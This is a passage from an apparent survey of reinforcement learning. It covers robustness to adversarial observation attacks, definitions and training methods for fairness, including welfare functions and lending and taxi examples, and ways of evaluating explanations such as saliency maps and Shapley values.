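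Independence can also make the policy too cautious. Suppose crossing the bridge takes 10 minutes, or 30 in heavy traffic, and traffic is heavy in exactly one direction each day, so a round trip always takes 40 minutes. With independent sets, the worst case is heavy traffic both ways, which takes 60 minutes, so the robust policy would be to take a ferry with a 50-minute round trip. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show an extreme case in a grid where some squares end the episode with a penalty. With a fairly large uncertainty set, robust value iteration produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal altogether.

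One alternative is to search for the worst setting of the whole simulator, such as a single friction value that applies everywhere. This rules out impossible combinations but makes the worst case harder to find. Another is to train an adversary that pushes the robot. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Pinto and colleagues in which training against such an adversary made policies more robust to changes in mass and friction.

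### Training on whole sets of observations

Attack-based training shows the policy one false observation at a time. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) instead pass every observation within the budget through the network at once. They represent the set as a zonotope, which is a centre plus several directions in which a point can move by a limited amount. In the previous section's example, the reading between 4 and 6 becomes $5 + \beta$, with $\beta$ between −1 and 1. Subtracting one copy of the reading from the other gives exactly 0, whereas interval propagation gave a range from −2 to 2. Nonlinear layers still require approximation, so the final set can be larger than the true one.

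During training, the robot takes the action at the centre of the output set. The loss improves this action in the usual way and penalises the logarithm of the set's diameter, which pulls every other action in the set towards the centre. One version passes sets only through the policy network, and another, which needs more computation, also passes them through the value network.

Wendl and colleagues then calculate the set of states the system could reach at each step under any sequence of disturbances within the budget. Adding up the worst reward in each set gives a guaranteed lower limit on the return, which certificates for single actions do not provide. They report formally verifying their controllers for disturbances up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. In a navigation task, verification time with their own software fell from 423 seconds to 2.

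Controllers trained against particular attacks resisted those attacks but had no better guaranteed return than ordinary ones. The two may still differ in robustness, because the guaranteed return is a lower bound and can be well below the true worst case. Set-based training succeeds partly because it makes the network easier to analyse.

The verified tasks are small, such as balancing a pendulum or flying a simulated quadrotor, and the policy networks have two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Verification needs the equations of motion, and current software can't handle the more complex robots in the MuJoCo simulator, so for Hopper, Wendl and colleagues could only test against random noise and the MAD attack. The version that needs less computation produces cautious policies that can do worse than ordinarily trained ones when disturbances are small or absent. In one task, its controller made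 the quadrotor climb more slowly and reach the target later.

### When the best policy is also the most robust

There may be no policy that is optimal against every attack from every state, so designers long assumed that robustness required some loss of return. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that no loss is necessary if every false observation the attacker is allowed to show has the same best action as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy then chooses the right action whatever the attacker does, so it loses no return under attack. No other policy can do better, because an attacked policy can't achieve a higher return than the ordinary optimum.

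Li and colleagues argue that exceptions to this condition are rare. They prove that exceptional states lie close to points where two actions tie for best or where the optimal value jumps, and they estimate the volume of the exceptional set at about $\varepsilon^d$ in a state space of $d$ dimensions. This small estimate is right only for isolated points. Where the best action changes across a boundary, the exceptional states form a band whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Volume is also a poor measure of importance. If a van's position may be wrong by 100 metres, "turn now" and "drive on" can look the same near every junction, where the choice matters. The optimal policy in the grid with traps failed for the same reason. The condition is more plausible in Atari games with a budget of one brightness level, since the picture still shows where everything is.

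A follow-up by Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), turned the condition into a restriction on the attacker and extended their training method to robots. Their theory assumes a finite number of actions. A robot's best motor force usually changes slightly with its state, so the condition would rarely hold exactly for robots.

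Li and colleagues (2024) also explain why ordinary training produces fragile policies even when a robust optimum exists. It reduces the average error, which can be tiny even when every state has a mistake nearby. For example, a policy might drive correctly along a road except in a strip one centimetre wide every 100 metres. It is wrong on 0.01 percent of the road, yet an attacker who can shift the position reading by 50 metres can always trigger a mistake. Li and colleagues therefore train CAR-DQN, a version of DQN, to reduce the largest errors within the attack budget.

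In the Atari game RoadRunner, training on the average error gave a natural return (the return without an attack) of 43,795, which fell to 0 under a PGD attack. Training on the largest errors gave a natural return of 49,500 and 48,230 under attack. In three other games, this method kept the natural return within about 2 percent of ordinary training or improved it. The tests used attacks on one observation at a time, not learned adversaries that plan over an episode.

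### Why training can lose return anyway

Even if the robust and ordinary optima coincide, training may not find them. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with training that maximises the return under the strongest attacker. The table also includes BARPO, their remedy, and gives the natural return followed by the worst-case return:

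| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 |
| Worst-case training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 |

Worst-case training improved the worst-case return on all three robots but reduced the natural return by 32 to 72 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to poor stationary points, which are policies that no small change improves. For example, suppose small changes lead from policy 1 to policy 2 to policy 3, with natural returns of 2, 5 and 9 and worst-case returns of 2, 0 and 8. Ordinary training reaches policy 3 because each step raises the natural return. Worst-case training stops at policy 1 because moving to policy 2 would lower the worst-case return from 2 to 0, even though policy 3 is better on both measures. In a test task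 with only two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stationary point.

BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation) uses a weaker attacker that changes the action probabilities as much as possible without directly minimising the return. In the example, policy 2 might score 3 against this attacker, so training could continue to policy 3. The full method also adds the ordinary PPO objective. Even without it, BARPO's natural return was 75 percent higher than that of worst-case training on Hopper and 156 percent higher on HalfCheetah, so the weaker attacker accounts for much of the improvement.

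On these robots, BARPO gives up little or no natural return compared with PPO, but its Walker2d policy still loses 43 percent of its return under attack in the worst case.

Andam and colleagues' results for Advis are less encouraging. On Hopper, Advis had the best worst-case return of six defences, at 1,569, but the lowest natural return, at 2,600. The other five had natural returns between 3,106 and 3,555. On Walker2d, Advis again had the best worst-case return, at 2,155, but its natural return was 4,627, while four of the other five had natural returns between 5,781 and 6,403. The loss in natural return was smaller on HalfCheetah, where Advis had 4,781 and the highest-scoring defence had 5,666.

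The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Andam and colleagues did not test BARPO and the differences in method described in the previous section also apply here. Other settings of Advis might reduce return less, and a more thorough search for attacks might lower BARPO's worst-case returns. The BARPO results show that much of the return lost in worst-case training is due to how the algorithm searches, but nobody has shown that the loss can always be avoided.

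### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Schott and colleagues weaken the attacker differently, by requiring its attacks to leave part of the return within reach of a policy that has adapted to them. If the best possible return from a situation is 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst attack, setting $\alpha = 0.6$ means that at least 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68 must remain achievable. The attacker can therefore distort observations heavily in open space, where the agent has time to recover, but only slightly on a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross.

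Nobody knows the best achievable return on a complex robot, so the algorithm estimates it with a slowly updated copy of the policy. A separate network predicts the return for different attack strengths, and the algorithm uses these predictions to keep most attacks within the limit. In tests on HalfCheetah, Schott and colleagues took a trained policy and trained it for another 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns over a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, but the $\alpha = 0.6$ policy had higher returns both with and without attacks. These experiments used gradient attacks on observations, and Schott and colleagues left attacks on the dynamics to future work.

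Some trade-offs remain even if training works perfectly. Suppose a route over a bridge earns 10 normally and 0 under attack, while a detour earns 8 normally and 7 under attack. No policy that must pick one of these routes in advance can have both a natural return of 10 and a worst-case return of 7. In Schott and colleagues' analysis, $\alpha$ acts roughly as the weight on the natural return. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the detour scores 7.6 and the bridge 6, so the policy takes the detour. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the detour scores 7.9 and the bridge 9, so it takes the bridge.

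Robust training can also weaken a policy in ways that neither natural nor worst-case return measures. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed the brightness, contrast and rotation of game images and found that ordinary policies withstood these changes better than policies trained with SA-Reg or RADIAL. Such changes can alter many pixels by much more than the attack budget used in training, so a policy that resists tiny, carefully chosen errors may still fail when the screen gets darker.

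## Fairness: choosing a definition, measuring it over time and training for it

A fairness test, unlike a test of generalisation or robustness, compares different people under the same policy, so the evaluator first has to decide what to compare. Researchers have compared the actions an agent prefers, the results for groups, the treatment of similar individuals, the treatment one person would have received as a member of another group, and the full list of returns. The same policy can be fair under one of these definitions and unfair under another.

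### Never preferring a worse action

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a definition based on actions. An action here is a choice that affects people, such as which group of applicants a firm recruits from. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A learning algorithm is fair if, with high probability, it obeys this rule in every state and at every step of its training:

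$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; P(a|s) \ge P(a'|s).$$

A firm may favour one group of applicants only if recruiting from it has a higher long-term value. If recruiting from two groups has the same long-term value, the firm must choose them with equal probability. The rule also applies during training because the firm rejects real applicants while it is still learning.

The rule doesn't reduce the reward a finished policy can earn, since there is always an optimal policy that satisfies it, but it can greatly slow down an algorithm that still has to learn the values. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of states in which "right" moves the agent one state along and "left" sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, so a fair algorithm must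 choose between them at random until it has reached the last state and can rule out this case. With 20 states, it has to pick "right" 19 times in a row by chance, which takes about a million steps on average. An unrestricted algorithm can get there in 19 steps. In general, with $k$ actions and $n$ states, the learning time grows at least as fast as $k^n$.

Allowing the algorithm to choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one does not remove the exponential growth. Jabbari and colleagues instead let it favour a worse action if that action's value is within $\alpha$ of the better one's. The number of steps their algorithm needs is then polynomial in the number of states but still exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions, $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is about 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the guarantee is of little practical use when distant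 rewards matter.

The definition also forbids too little. Jabbari and colleagues note that a firm could recruit from group A whenever A is better and choose at random whenever B is better. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, add that the reward may reflect the company's interests rather than those of the people affected. For example, a card company could check more payments from a continent with more fraud, which would burden honest customers there.

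### Comparing groups, individuals and imagined alternatives

Group definitions of fairness compare rates of favourable decisions between groups. Statistical parity requires the same rate in each group. Equal opportunity requires the same rate only among the people in each group who deserve a favourable decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and a firm hires 30 qualified men and 20 qualified women. The hiring rates are 30 and 20 percent, which violates statistical parity. But the firm hires half of the qualified applicants in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity. To check equal opportunity, an evaluator also has to know how many of the rejected applicants in each group were qualified.

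Return parity compares what each group receives over a whole episode, for example by requiring $|J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)| \le d$. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Wen and colleagues and by Satija and colleagues that imposes such limits. The delivery policy with 24 on-time parcels in each district has a gap of 0, and the one with 29 and 19 has a gap of 10. A policy that delivered 5 parcels in each district would also have a gap of 0, so parity is only useful alongside a measure of how much people receive.

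The evaluator also has to choose the period over which to measure fairness. Cimpean and colleagues use a sliding window of recent decisions and warn that fairness over a long window does not guarantee fairness within parts of it. A bank that approves only men in January and only women in February can have equal approval rates over the two months. A short window, however, may contain too few people from one group for a reliable comparison, and small gaps that always favour the same group can add up across windows.

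Individual fairness requires similar people to have similar chances of each action, so it needs a definition of similarity. Cimpean and colleagues found that three formulas for the distance between people gave mostly similar results in a simulated hiring task, but that the choice of formula changed the measured fairness considerably in fraud detection. They also compared two measures of individual fairness. One uses the action probabilities for every pair of people, and the other compares each decision with those for the five most similar people. Policies trained for one measure did poorly on the other.

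Counterfactual fairness requires that a person be treated as they would have been if they belonged to another group. For example, a woman should have the same chance of being hired as she would have had if she were a man. Checking this requires a causal model of what gender affects. Deleting gender from the data is not enough, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. In a sequence of decisions, the earlier decisions might also have been different if she were a man, so the evaluator has to reconstruct the whole history under that assumption.

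### Equal treatment today and harm later

A loan changes the borrower's finances, so a lending rule affects who will qualify later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models one round of this feedback. In the model, two groups have different distributions of credit scores, and a borrower's expected change in score depends on their current score. The paper shows that common fairness rules can lower a group's average score even when a lender seeking only profit would have raised it. Experiments on FICO credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

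In an invented example with the same structure, a bank has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. Repaying raises the borrower's score by 50 points, and defaulting lowers it by 100.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Bank's average gain per loan | Borrower's average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
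| 90% | 60% | 10% | +0.5 | +35 |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | −0.5 | +5 |
| 50% | 20% | 70% | −1.5 | −25 |

The next table compares four lending rules. The changes in score are averages over everyone in the group, including rejected applicants, whose scores stay the same.

| Rule | Loans per 100 applicants (A, B) | Bank's profit | Change in A's scores | Change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 60, 10 | 275 | +21 | +3.5 |
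| Equal approval rates | 60, 60 | 220 | +21 | −3.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 60, 64 | 214 | +21 | −4.1 |
| Highest profit in A, best for scores in B | 60, 30 | 265 | +21 | +4.5 |

Under equal approval rates, the bank keeps lending to 60 percent of group A because that group is large and profitable. To match this rate in group B, it must lend to 30 people who have only an even chance of repaying, and their defaults outweigh the gains of the others. Liu and colleagues plot such effects as an outcome curve. In this example, the curve for group B rises until the bank approves 30 percent of applicants, then declines, falling below zero at 48 percent.

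The result depends on the assumed effect of a default. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 50 points instead of 100, equal approval rates would raise group B's average score by 8 points, compared with 4 under the most profitable rule. The example therefore shows only that equal approval rates can do harm.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues used simulation to extend this kind of model to many rounds. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) reports the same three measures they did: the change in each group's distribution of credit scores, the total number of loans each group receives, and the share of creditworthy applicants who receive loans over the whole episode. An evaluator needs all three. In the example, equal approval rates give group B six times as many loans but lower its average score.

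*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in simulations, adding a standard fairness constraint to a long-term objective did not necessarily produce long-term fairness. Lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), this can make fairness-aware algorithms behave like ordinary PPO, because they cannot correct unfairness in the population as a whole. *FairSense* (2025) describes how rejected people may stop applying, or apply elsewhere and lower their scores through repeated credit checks. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) lets each group's application rate respond to past decisions. It also explains that this research relies on simulators because measuring long-term harm in reality would require a lender to use rules that it expected to fail.

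If a lender knows how its decisions change people's scores, it can choose the result it wants and work backwards to a policy. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) first choose a target, such as the same distribution of scores in both groups, then search for a fixed policy that brings the population to that state from any starting point and keeps it there. The method needs enough data to estimate the effects of decisions and assumes that these effects stay constant. Reinforcement learning can work without a model of these effects, but it needs far more data and has to use policies repeatedly before they are fully trained.

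### Welfare functions and a taxi with two districts

A welfare function turns the list of returns into a single number, so it can account for both the total and how that total is distributed. Each return can belong to a district, a patient or, for a language model, a group of people who rate its answers.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, want a welfare function to have three properties. It should rise if somebody gains and nobody loses. It should stay the same if two people swap returns. And it should rise if a better-off person gives part of their return to a worse-off person without reversing the difference between them. The generalised Gini function has all three. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$, and gives lower returns more weight:

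$$W_{\text{Gini}} = w_1 v_{(1)} + w_2 v_{(2)} + \dots + w_n v_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

Equal weights would make this the average return, and setting every weight except $w_1$ to zero would make it the return of the worst-off person. Nash welfare is the $n$th root of the product of the returns, so it is zero if anyone's return is zero.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates the difference with a taxi that serves two districts, A and B. It starts in A and has time for three moves, so it can give three rides in A, one ride in each district, or two rides in B. The last column uses Gini weights of 0.7 for the worse-off district and 0.3 for the better-off one.

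| Rides in A and B | Sum | Lowest | Nash | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

One ride in each district scores highest on the lowest return, Nash welfare and the Gini function. It can't score highest on a weighted sum with fixed weights for A and B, just as no fixed penalty selected policy C in the warehouse. If A has weight $w$ and B has $1-w$, the three options score $3w$, 1 and $2(1-w)$. For (1, 1) to score highest, $w$ would have to be both below 1/3 and above 1/2. The Gini function can select (1, 1) because its weights depend on which district is worse off.

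### Fair on average or fair in every run

Suppose the taxi tosses a biased coin each morning, serving only A with probability 0.4 and only B with probability 0.6. The expected number of rides per day is 1.2 in each district (0.4 × 3 in A and 0.6 × 2 in B). The Gini function gives these averages a score of 1.2, which is higher than the 1.0 for one ride in each district, even though one district gets no rides every day.

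The result depends on whether an engineer averages the returns and then applies the welfare function, $W(\mathbb{E}[G])$, or applies it to each run and then averages the scores, $\mathbb{E}[W(G)]$. For the coin toss, the second method gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, so one ride in each district is better. With Nash welfare, the coin toss scores 1.2 by the first method and 0 by the second. For welfare functions that favour equality, such as these, the second method never gives a higher score than the first.

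Peng and colleagues consider the welfare of average returns reasonable for repeated decisions. If the same residents need taxis all year, the coin toss gives them more rides in the long run. A coin toss would be a bad way to allocate something each person needs once, or needs every day, such as dialysis.

Fairness in each run may require a policy to remember who has already benefited. To give one ride in each district, the taxi must carry a passenger the first time it is in A and drive to B the next time, so its location alone does not determine the right action. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) gives an example in which two people have already received 10 and 0. One action would add (0, 10) and the other (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the future rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favours (5, 5). The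 totals, (10, 10) and (15, 5), score 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is the fairer choice.

Peng and colleagues prove that a policy can choose the best action from the current state, each person's accumulated reward and the number of steps left, without the full history. Their algorithm, RAVI, rounds the accumulated rewards to a grid and works backwards from the last step. The grid grows exponentially with the number of people. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, it has about ten thousand combinations for two people and ten billion for five.

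On a larger taxi task with five queues of passengers, RAVI averaged a Nash welfare of 2.31. An earlier method that also uses past rewards scored 1.18, and equal fixed weights scored 0. With two queues and welfare defined as the lowest return, RAVI scored 3.00, while a simple policy that divided its time between the queues scored 4.07. The researchers used a coarser grid than their guarantee requires.

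Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that when only average returns matter, some policy that ignores history is optimal, as long as it may choose actions at random. The optimal policy can still depend on the starting state. Cousins and colleagues show that if one person begins with an advantage, a fair policy may have to favour the other afterwards.

### Training with Gini weights

Siddique and colleagues (2020) adapted policy-gradient methods such as PPO to the Gini function. The procedure repeats four steps:

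1. Run the policy and estimate the expected return of each person.
2. Sort the people by return and give the largest weight to the worst-off.
3. For each recorded action, calculate a separate advantage for each person and add them up using these weights.
4. Update the policy with the combined advantage.

In the delivery example, suppose the harbour gets 29 on-time parcels a day and the hill gets 19. An action that gains the harbour one parcel and loses the hill half a parcel has a total advantage of +0.5, so ordinary training makes it more likely. With weights of 0.7 for the hill and 0.3 for the harbour, the advantage is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, so training makes the action slightly less likely. If the hill later overtakes the harbour, the weights swap.

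These swaps can cause overcorrection. Cousins and colleagues consider two actions that each benefit a different person. Standard policy iteration, which replaces the whole policy at each update, can alternate forever between serving only one person and serving only the other, although the fair policy picks each action half the time. Exploration can also fail when a third action gives each person 2/3, while the first two each give one person 1. The third action is the best compromise, but an algorithm that explores for each person's benefit in turn may hardly try it.

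Siddique and colleagues tested their method on balancing the populations of two species, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and sharing a computer network between 16 hosts. In all three tasks, the Gini versions of PPO and a related method had higher Gini welfare and less variation between returns than the originals. In 2025, Siddique, Li and Cao added accumulated rewards and random choice to a method based on DQN, which raised Gini welfare further. In one task, this version collected more in total, which made its returns more unequal than those of some alternatives, so a measure of inequality alone would have ranked it lower.

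Engineers can also train a policy to keep the gap between groups within a limit, using the multiplier method described earlier for constraints. Unlike a limit, a welfare function allows a larger gap if the gains are big enough.

### Correcting decisions while the system runs

A fairness shield overrides some of a trained system's decisions without changing the system itself. *Fairness Shields* (2024) introduces shields that keep the difference between groups' rates of favourable decisions within a limit. Suppose a programme will consider four people from each of two groups, and the acceptance rates may differ by at most 25 percentage points. If three of the four people from group A have been accepted, at least two from group B must be accepted. If the system rejects the first two people from group B, the shield has to approve the last two.

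It might have been better to step in earlier, when the system was close to accepting somebody, so the shield plans ahead. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the calculation as dynamic programming with the fairness limit as a hard constraint and a penalty for each intervention. The shield works backwards from the final decision, rules out choices that could lead to a violation, and picks the remaining option with the lowest expected penalty.

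For a fixed number of decisions, the guarantee holds in every run. Shields that work over repeated periods also need each group to appear often enough. In tests on classifiers, the loss of utility was usually small and grew as the limit became stricter. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) uses probabilistic interventions, with a guarantee that fairness converges in the long run. All of these shields control decisions but not their later consequences, so a shield that enforced equal approval rates at the bank in the example would lower group B's credit scores just as reliably as a policy trained to equalise those rates.

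### Changing the data before training

Counterfactual fairness can be pursued by changing the data before training. *PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that does this for policies learned from recorded decisions, such as past treatments in a health programme. The library's preprint, *PyCFRL* (2025), describes a preprocessor that replaces the recorded states with new ones that the sensitive attribute does not affect. A standard algorithm then trains a policy on the new data. When the data are limited, the library splits them into five parts and processes each part with a model trained on the other four, which reduces overfitting.

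*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a newer method that uses a person's rank within their group. In a simplified example, a patient from group X has an activity score of 40, higher than the scores of 70 percent of group X patients with the same history. In group Y, the score at that rank is 50. The preprocessor describes the patient by both scores, 40 and 50. A patient from group Y with a score of 50 gets the same description, so the policy must treat the two alike.

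This works only if the patient would have held the same rank in the other group, which nobody can observe. Errors in the estimated ranks can also leave traces of the sensitive attribute in the data. The preprocessor needs each person's group to convert their score, so an organisation that is not allowed to record the attribute cannot use the method. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) proposes an earlier version of the approach, proves that it controls unfairness as the amount of data grows, and applies it to data from a digital health study.

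### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the total or average return that a policy gives up to be fairer. In the taxi example, giving each district one ride reduces the total by a third from the three rides available in A. The coin toss averages 2.4 rides in total, so fairness on average reduces the total by only a fifth. In the lending example, equal approval rates cost the bank 20 percent of its profit and still harm group B. The rule that raises group B's scores the most costs the bank less than 4 percent.

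Cimpean and colleagues measured the trade-off in two simulations. In the first, an agent builds a team of 100 employees from applicants who resemble the Belgian population. In the second, it decides which card payments to check over a week. They extended the MDP with a record of the individuals and groups each decision affects and, where available, feedback on whether the decision was correct. They then trained a Pareto conditioned network, which selects an action based on the state, the desired totals for reward and fairness, and the number of steps left. A user can request different trade-offs from the same network.

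In hiring, the agent achieved high group fairness with what Cimpean and colleagues call a minor loss of reward. This is partly because agents trained only for reward in this simulation were already close to perfect on every measure of group fairness. Individual fairness conflicted more with reward. In fraud detection, the two continents had different rates of fraud, and policies that emphasised reward more did worse on predictive parity, which requires checked payments to be equally likely to be fraudulent in each group.

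The researchers also added a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for hiring men. Measured individual fairness went up, which they found counterintuitive. A better score on one fairness measure therefore doesn't prove that the reward is unbiased.

Other measured losses are modest. Siddique and colleagues (2020) describe the increase in average waiting time at their simulated junction as limited. Sometimes there is no loss. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) reports on a study by Li, Raymond and Bergman that used 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. An algorithm that explored less familiar kinds of applicants more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic people among those selected for interview, and the candidates it selected were more likely to be hired. Supervised learning also improved hiring rates, but it chose far fewer Black and Hispanic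 applicants. Fairness involved no loss here because the firm had been overlooking good candidates, which is not true of every task.

### Who chooses the welfare function

Critics can reasonably object that a welfare function is a political choice presented as mathematics. Cousins and colleagues agree that algorithm designers should not dictate what fairness means. They would have society, governments, the affected groups and other interested parties agree on a welfare function, which the algorithm would then optimise.

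Adding up everyone's rewards is also a welfare function, so leaving the function unspecified does not avoid the choice. Cousins and colleagues compare the options through a thought experiment in which the designer of a society must then live in it. A designer who will get a random position should maximise the average return, while one who will get the worst position should maximise the lowest return, even if almost everything then goes to a person whose situation hardly improves. Experiments can show the effects of each welfare function, but they cannot determine which one is right.

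Choosing the weights and units is also a political decision. In the taxi example, the Gini function ranks one ride in each district highest only if the worse-off district has a weight above 2/3. At 0.65, every ride would go to A. Now suppose rides in B are shorter and the designer counts each as half a ride. With the original weights, the options (3, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) score 0.9, 0.65 and 0.3, so B gets no rides. Nash welfare still favours serving both districts, because rescaling one district's returns does not change its ranking of the options. A designer can make these choices easier to challenge by publishing the weights and units at which the preferred policy changes.

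Another response, proposed by Cimpean and colleagues and by Siddique, Li and Cao, is to train many policies and let the people affected compare the results. This postpones only part of the decision. As Cimpean and colleagues acknowledge, for most algorithms the fairness measures to optimise must be specified before training. Somebody therefore still has to choose those measures, and the groups they compare, before seeing any results.

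## Explainability: measuring whether people can follow a policy, and getting one they can

The depot manager can follow the nine-rule card because the card is the policy. To explain the network, an engineer has to produce something separate, such as a diagram or a simplified copy. People may fail to understand this explanation, and even one they understand may misrepresent the network, so an evaluator has to check for both problems.

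### What an explanation can cover

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which reviews more than 250 papers, sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events, or the whole policy. For the van, these would explain why it turned left at 10:15, why it took all morning to reach the hill, and how it generally orders its deliveries. It also describes an older classification, by Milani and colleagues, which includes explanations that trace behaviour back to training. An engineer might find, for example, that the van avoids a street because of a few traffic jams simulated during training.

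Anyone can trace a readable policy's rules to see why it acted as it did, but this doesn't explain why training produced those rules. Explanations added to a policy range from heat maps of the input to the written reasoning of language models.

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes the effort of working out one action from that of reading the whole policy, and the two can differ greatly. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes decision trees with about 1,800 yes-or-no questions each and a maximum depth of 15. Working out one action takes at most 15 comparisons, but hardly anyone could keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore does not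 count very deep trees as simulatable, even though a computer can list the rules behind any action.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the network's score for each action changes, and repeats this across the image. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, such a map can have a bright spot over a gap in the wall. The bright spot shows that blurring the gap changes the action scores, but it doesn't establish that the agent has learned to aim there, even though sending the ball through the gap is a good way to score.

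Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by moving the bricks sideways. If the agent looked for gaps, the gap should have stayed about equally bright wherever it was. But it became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on location and not just on the gap.

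They ran two more tests in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character, which suggested the agent used the score to find its way. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, randomised it or kept resetting it to zero. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same, so the maps could not show which changes would reduce reward the most. Enemies also seemed to look brighter on the maps as they approached the player, but measurements showed almost no relation between distance and brightness.

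Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, which no obvious experiment could disprove. The researchers' own experiments show that a plausible reading of a map can be false, but they cover only one training algorithm and two games, so they don't show that every saliency map misleads. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to generate hypotheses and then changing the environment to test them. If a map of the van's inputs highlights the clock, for example, an engineer can change the clock and see whether the route changes.

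### Shapley values

Shapley values assign each input a number for its contribution to a decision. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For input $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

Here $v(C)$ is the average probability of the chosen action when only the inputs in $C$ are known. The formula averages how much adding input $i$ changes this probability, over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

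Suppose the van's network has two inputs, a traffic report and a clock, and in the current state it sends the van over the bridge with probability 0.9. The average probability is 0.3 with neither input known, 0.5 with only the traffic report and 0.4 with only the clock. The traffic report adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The clock's two contributions are 0.1 and 0.4, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.3 and 0.9.

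A network can't run with an input missing, so $v(C)$ has to come from an average over possible values of the unknown inputs. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) averages over the states that the policy visits and that match the known inputs. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose the network reads only the traffic report, and traffic is heavy at exactly the same hours every day. The clock is then as informative as the traffic report, so the probability is 0.9 when either input is known, and each gets a value of 0.3. Yet changing the clock alone would not alter the van's route. As with saliency maps, an engineer has to change the input to find out whether it affects the policy's choice.

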